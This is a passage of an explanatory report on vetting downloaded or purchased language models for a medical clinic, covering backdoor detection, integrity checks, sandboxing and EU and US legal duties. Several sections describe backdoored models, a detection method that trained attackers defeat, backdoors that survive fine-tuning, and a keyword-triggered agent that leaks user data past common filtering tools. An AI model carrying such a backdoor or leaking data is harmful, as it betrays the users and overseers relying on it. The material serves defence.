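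Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect at all. It subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. On its own this says little, because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to respond to the same tokens. Khilar therefore also measures a few clean fine-tunes and calculates

*z* = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

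for every token. The token with the highest *z* was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models with fewer than 500 million weights. The clinic could make the clean fine-tunes itself, as five are enough.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoors to keep this score low, the method found none of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a related method that looks for poisoned adapters. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

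### What can the clinic do without finding the backdoor?

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor from the weights, but the backdoor would return if the same poisoned data were used again, and the clinic can't afford to retrain a language model. It can afford fine-tuning, but that is unreliable, as the clinic's third route showed. In Bober-Irizar's experiments, one round of fine-tuning erased the backdoor that had been edited directly into the weights, while the backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly.

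Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a network that ordinary further training doesn't change. An owner would notice that such a model learns nothing, but they also showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Reese and colleagues conclude that existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee that it is gone.

Filtering the input can block a backdoor even if nobody knows its trigger. For the loan model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the results. This cancels the backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows how much noise the bank uses can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change, and adding more noise makes decisions on unaltered applications worse.

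Text is harder to filter because a date or place name looks harmless. *SilentCall* cites an attack by Zhang and Pei in which a keyword makes an agent send out the user's information disguised as a search request. Two common filtering tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, didn't stop it.

Limiting the model's permissions works whatever the trigger is. The backdoor in *SilentCall* can leak passwords only if the agent can read them and contact an outside computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise describes a data leak that depended on permissions the agent didn't need. The sandbox described earlier would prevent such leaks from the clinic's model, but a doctor would still have to check draft letters against the patient's notes to catch a wrong dose.

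## What should be checked before a received model runs, and who is responsible?

The clinic can decide what it needs to know before a model sees patients' notes, although it can't rule out a hidden backdoor. The order of the checks matters because loading a file to test it is dangerous if nobody has checked its format, and testing the letters a model writes is pointless if the software later fetches different files.

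### The checks in order

| Step | Threat | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the publisher | impostors and reused account names | look for a link to the account on the developer's own website; if there is none, choose another model |
| 2. Pin the revision | new files under an old name | keep a private copy and use only that |
| 3. Verify the signature or an independently obtained hash | altered files | ask another organisation for the hashes of its copy; otherwise keep the model away from sensitive data |
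| 4. Reject or convert unsafe formats | code that runs on loading | reject any model that needs custom code nobody has read |
| 5. Scan the files and read the chat template | known malware and hidden instructions | if no scanner supports the format, record the file as unscanned, not as clean |
| 6. Load the model in a sandbox | attacks that the scanner missed | use a spare computer with no network connection and no patient data |
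| 7. Test its behaviour | ordinary errors and some backdoors | allow only uses where a person checks every answer |
| 8. Approve it and record why | an untested copy coming into use | don't use the model yet |
| 9. Recheck after every update | a good version giving way to a bad one | repeat a fixed set of tests at regular intervals |

If a signature check fails, the clinic should not run the model, because the files or the signer are not the ones it expected. If there is no signature, which is still common, the clinic can look for a hash from an independent source. Two websites that both copied a hash from Hugging Face count as one source.

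Converting a pickle to safetensors produces a new file with a new hash, so the clinic should verify the original first, convert it in a sandbox, and record both hashes. The same applies to compression, which can also change how a model behaves, so the later steps should use the file that will run.

For the behaviour test, suppose the clinic runs the model on 300 past notes and a doctor finds no serious error in the letters. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The clinic can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of letters contain a serious error, provided that future notes resemble the test notes. At 40 letters a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean a serious error every two or three days, so doctors have to keep checking the letters. The test also can't rule out a backdoor whose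 trigger wasn't in the notes.

The approval record should list the source, the commit, the hash of every file, the signer, the scanner's version, the test results and the model's permissions. It should also name the person who approved the model and note any missing evidence. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cybersecurity agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, recommends keeping such records in a registry of approved versions.

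A registry works best if software enforces it. The clinic's server can hash the model each time it starts and refuse to load any file that isn't in the registry. Hashing the clinic's 5 GB file would take about ten seconds.

An update to anything used with the model can matter as much as new weights. If only the chat template has changed, the clinic can compare the old and new versions line by line, but it should also repeat the behaviour test. It should test the model again after updating the software that runs it. If researchers report a fault in the base model it was built from, the clinic should recheck the model even if its files haven't changed.

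### The clinic's three routes

| Check | Downloads Qwen's GGUF file | Buys the letters app | Fine-tunes Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Qwen's account, confirmed outside the hub | the vendor; the clinic has only the vendor's word for the base model | Qwen for the base; the clinic for the result |
| Revision | commit hash | impossible if the vendor can switch models without a new app version | commit hash for the base; the clinic's own version number for the result |
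| Signature or hash | possible, if there is a signature or an independent hash | the app's signature covers only the package; impossible for an encrypted or remote model | possible for the base; impossible for the result, which has no outside reference |
| Format and scan | scan the file and read its template | often impossible for the model itself | check the base and the training software; save the result as safetensors |
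| Sandbox | own server without internet access | the tablet's own restrictions on apps; blocking the network works only if the app can run offline | isolate both training and use |
| Behaviour | past notes | past notes, repeated regularly | past notes that were not in the training data |
| Record | hashes, tests and approval | app version, test date and the vendor's statements | the full training record as well |
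| Update | when the clinic chooses | possibly without notice | after each training run |
| What makes up for the gaps | restricted permissions | a contract and monitoring | control over who can change the letters, code and weights |

The checks on the app have the most gaps, because the vendor controls the evidence. A contract can require the vendor to identify the model, announce changes in advance and report security incidents. NCSC-NZ's guidance also suggests audit rights, limits on using the customer's data for training, and terms on continuity of service. With audit rights, the clinic could have a specialist examine the model at the vendor's office without receiving a copy.

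A contract can't stop a thief from replacing the model on the vendor's server, and the vendor may not notice if one does. So the clinic should also monitor the app, for example by running the same 50 invented notes through it every Monday and comparing the letters with the previous week's. If the app always chooses the most likely next token, any change in wording suggests a new model, template or software version. If it chooses tokens at random, the clinic has to look for larger changes, such as missing doses or a different style. Either comparison could miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

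Restricting the model's permissions helps on all three routes. The letters model only has to read one patient's notes and produce a draft, so it doesn't need permission to send email, open a web page or search other patients' records. If the vendor says the app needs internet access to draft a letter, the clinic should ask why, and ask where the notes go.

### A gate that decides what gets in

A large organisation may receive hundreds of models, and different teams will apply the checks differently. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a program whose checks a model must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The same model could go through the gate twice, before fine-tuning and again before use.

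The gate checks two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software packages, settings and hardware used to make the model, along with details of the run. Release claims cover what the user receives: the name and hash, the file format, any custom code, scan and test results, and the permissions the model needs. Signatures tie the claims to the model's hash, so a supplier can't attach one model's clean scan report to another.

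The program then applies the organisation's policy and decides whether to allow, quarantine or block the model. It also records the reasons. For the clinic, a simple policy might be:

- **Block** the model if its signature is invalid, its hash doesn't match, or loading it would run unknown code.
- **Quarantine** it if there is no signature or independent hash, or if no scanner could read the file.
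- **Allow** it if all the required evidence is present and the requested permissions are acceptable.

In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub to fine-tune it. The model has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run when the model is loaded. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a safer format or a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can also load the model there. If loading the model opens an unexpected connection to an outside computer, the gate changes its decision from quarantine to block.

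This design is sensible because many honest publishers don't sign their models, and a gate that blocked every unsigned model would be unusable. But quarantine only postpones the decision until a person reviews the evidence. If most downloads are quarantined, busy staff may start approving them without reviewing it.

The proposal has not yet been fully evaluated. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a copy of the torchtriton attack, malicious models that the MalHug team collected, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms on harmless models, how often staff make exceptions, and how often quarantine notices include next steps for staff. They have not yet reported results for any of these.

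Tan and colleagues plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100%, so the figure will mean little without the false-alarm rate. The paper lists GGUF alongside safetensors among its reference practices for storing models, but a rule that admitted every GGUF file would have let in the Mir2k models. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors and that a determined attacker may adapt to the gate.

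### What the official guidance recommends

The March 2026 guidance is an Australian publication co-signed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from six other countries. The NSA belongs to the US defence department, but the guidance is general advice and doesn't bind companies or military contractors. The agencies tell each organisation to choose its own priorities according to its risks.

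Much of the agencies' advice matches the steps above, including their recommendations to use hashes, signatures and formats that can't run code, test each new version before approving it, and monitor models during use. The agencies also warn that a hash doesn't reveal changes made before publication, and that a comparison with old test results is invalid if somebody has tampered with those results. The clinic should therefore store its test notes and the correct answers where the model's supplier can't change them.

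The clinic shouldn't treat pruning, compression or fine-tuning as a substitute for checking the base model. The agencies describe these methods as effective ways to disrupt malware hidden in a model, and say that using them beforehand can reduce some poisoning attacks. Changing the weights can scramble a program stored in their digits, but several of the backdoors described earlier survived fine-tuning, so the recommendation needs more caution than the agencies give it.

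In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar advice in July 2024 in SP 800-218A, a publication on secure development of generative AI. It recommends that organisations verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model they acquire, and scan and test it before use. The advice also covers adapters and configuration settings, which a check of the weights alone would miss. It is voluntary, like NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework.

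### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. An organisation that uses a system under its own name can also be the provider, even if it never sells it. A deployer uses a system in its work.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Qwen3-8B, which came out in April 2025.

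Providers that release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, including the requirement to give information to companies building on their models. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A clinic that uses a small open model may therefore be legally entitled to less information than a customer of a closed one, although it can inspect the files itself.

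Fine-tuning rarely makes somebody the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

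Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. One pass through the clinic's 10 million tokens of letters would therefore take about

6 × (8.2 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup>

operations, which is nearly 70,000 times below even the lower threshold. Above the threshold, a modifier's duties would cover only its own changes.

Changing what a system is for can matter much more. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems for sorting emergency patients. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

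- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to one, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A tool that only turns a doctor's notes into a draft letter is probably not high-risk. If the clinic started using the same model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, the clinic could take on a provider's duties, even without changing the model's weights. Those duties include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

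Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't require them to check hashes or test a model's descent. The clinic's approval record would go beyond the logs and help the clinic show which model it was using when something went wrong.

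The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and August 2028 for products. An EU clinic with a possible high-risk use should check the current version of the Act before relying on these dates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, including apps. It mainly binds manufacturers, such as the vendor of the letters app. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

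Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check components they get from others, keep an inventory of software components and provide security updates. A vendor that builds Qwen3-8B into its app will have good reason to keep the evidence from steps 1 to 5. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties. The clinic wouldn't take on those duties by fine-tuning a model for its own use. The Act doesn't cover medical devices that fall under the EU's medical-device rules.

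### Duties under US defence law

The US defence budget law for the 2026 financial year, which took effect on 18 December 2025, includes some model checks. Section 1512, reproduced in the public AI law database AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must cover threats including attacks through model files, tampering and supply-chain attacks. A report to Congress on the Pentagon's current practices was due by 31 August 2026. Both deadlines have passed, but the Pentagon may not have met them.

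Section 1513 will matter more to suppliers. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon has to develop a security framework for AI it acquires and make the framework binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. The framework covers weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate a model, and has to address data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. Requirements are stricter where theft or tampering would do more damage.

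The law also requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series where feasible. SP 800-218A belongs to that series, so its advice, which is voluntary for the clinic, could become a contract requirement for a defence supplier.

Contractors may have to wait for the details because Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as the law firm Crowell points out in *CMMC for AI?*. The Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. An earlier cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors began with a similar law for the 2020 financial year and took years to complete. Many companies were still unprepared when it arrived.

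### Rules based on the country of origin

Some US rules exclude models because of who developed them. Section 1532 of the same law (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*) required the Pentagon, by mid-January 2026, to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by High Flyer and companies linked to it. Contractors may not use such AI in their work on Pentagon contracts. The Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions for purposes such as research or security testing. Section 6604 bars DeepSeek from the systems of US intelligence agencies, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*.

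Section 1532 also told the Secretary to consider excluding AI from a wider group of companies, including any other company based in China, if the AI poses a national security risk. Contractors have to stop using AI from one of these companies only if the Secretary issues guidance against it. A clinic treating soldiers under a Pentagon contract therefore couldn't use a DeepSeek model for that work, but the section doesn't automatically rule out Qwen.

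Civilian agencies have a similar rule. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products, and it published the order in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but it doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using these products (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*). As of mid-October, the US had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

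There is a serious case for such rules. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the government could press a developer to plant a backdoor or hand over users' data. Tests could easily miss the backdoor. An agency that foreign spies are likely to target may reasonably decide that a Chinese model isn't worth the risk when other models would do the job. The March 2026 guidance also tells organisations to consider who owns a supplier, because owners can influence a model and ownership can change.

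The argument is strongest for online services. If a doctor types notes into an app that sends them to a server in another country, the company there can read them, even if its model is safe. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of concerns about data collection and leaks. A downloaded model on a server without internet access can't send notes to its developer, although it could still contain a backdoor that changes the letters.

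Country of origin is a weak guide for judging a particular file, though. A rule that accepted American names and rejected Chinese ones would have admitted the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter and the fake Llama model while rejecting Qwen's genuine release. Such a rule can also create false confidence in a domestic model when an attacker has altered it or poisoned its training data. A country rule deals with the risk that the developer is hostile, so an organisation that adopts one still needs all the other checks.

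The rules are hard to apply to derivative models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released models made by further training Llama models from Meta, an American company. DeepSeek "developed" these models in the ordinary sense, even though most of the training took place at Meta. An American company can also fine-tune DeepSeek's weights and release the result under its own name. Section 1532 covers AI and "successor" AI that DeepSeek developed, but doesn't specify whether another company's derivative counts. The order for civilian agencies is broader because it includes third-party products.

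An agency then has to find out which of its products contain DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes this as a major tracking challenge. A bill of materials would help if vendors filled it in honestly, and a lineage test could check their entries where the weights are available. For a model that runs on a vendor's server, the agency may have to rely on a contract.

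China's government objects to the rules themselves. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes officials who call national security a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The officials have an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban on all models with Chinese ancestors would hurt users. Most of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count were built on Qwen, so such a ban would rule out most of the fine-tuned models a small clinic might choose from.

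The clinic, which has no government contract, could reasonably avoid services that send patients' notes to a country whose laws it doesn't trust, and judge downloaded models mainly by the checks above. A defence ministry has more to fear from a hostile developer and more money to spend on alternatives, so it has better reasons to exclude a model because of its origin, even when the model passes every other check.
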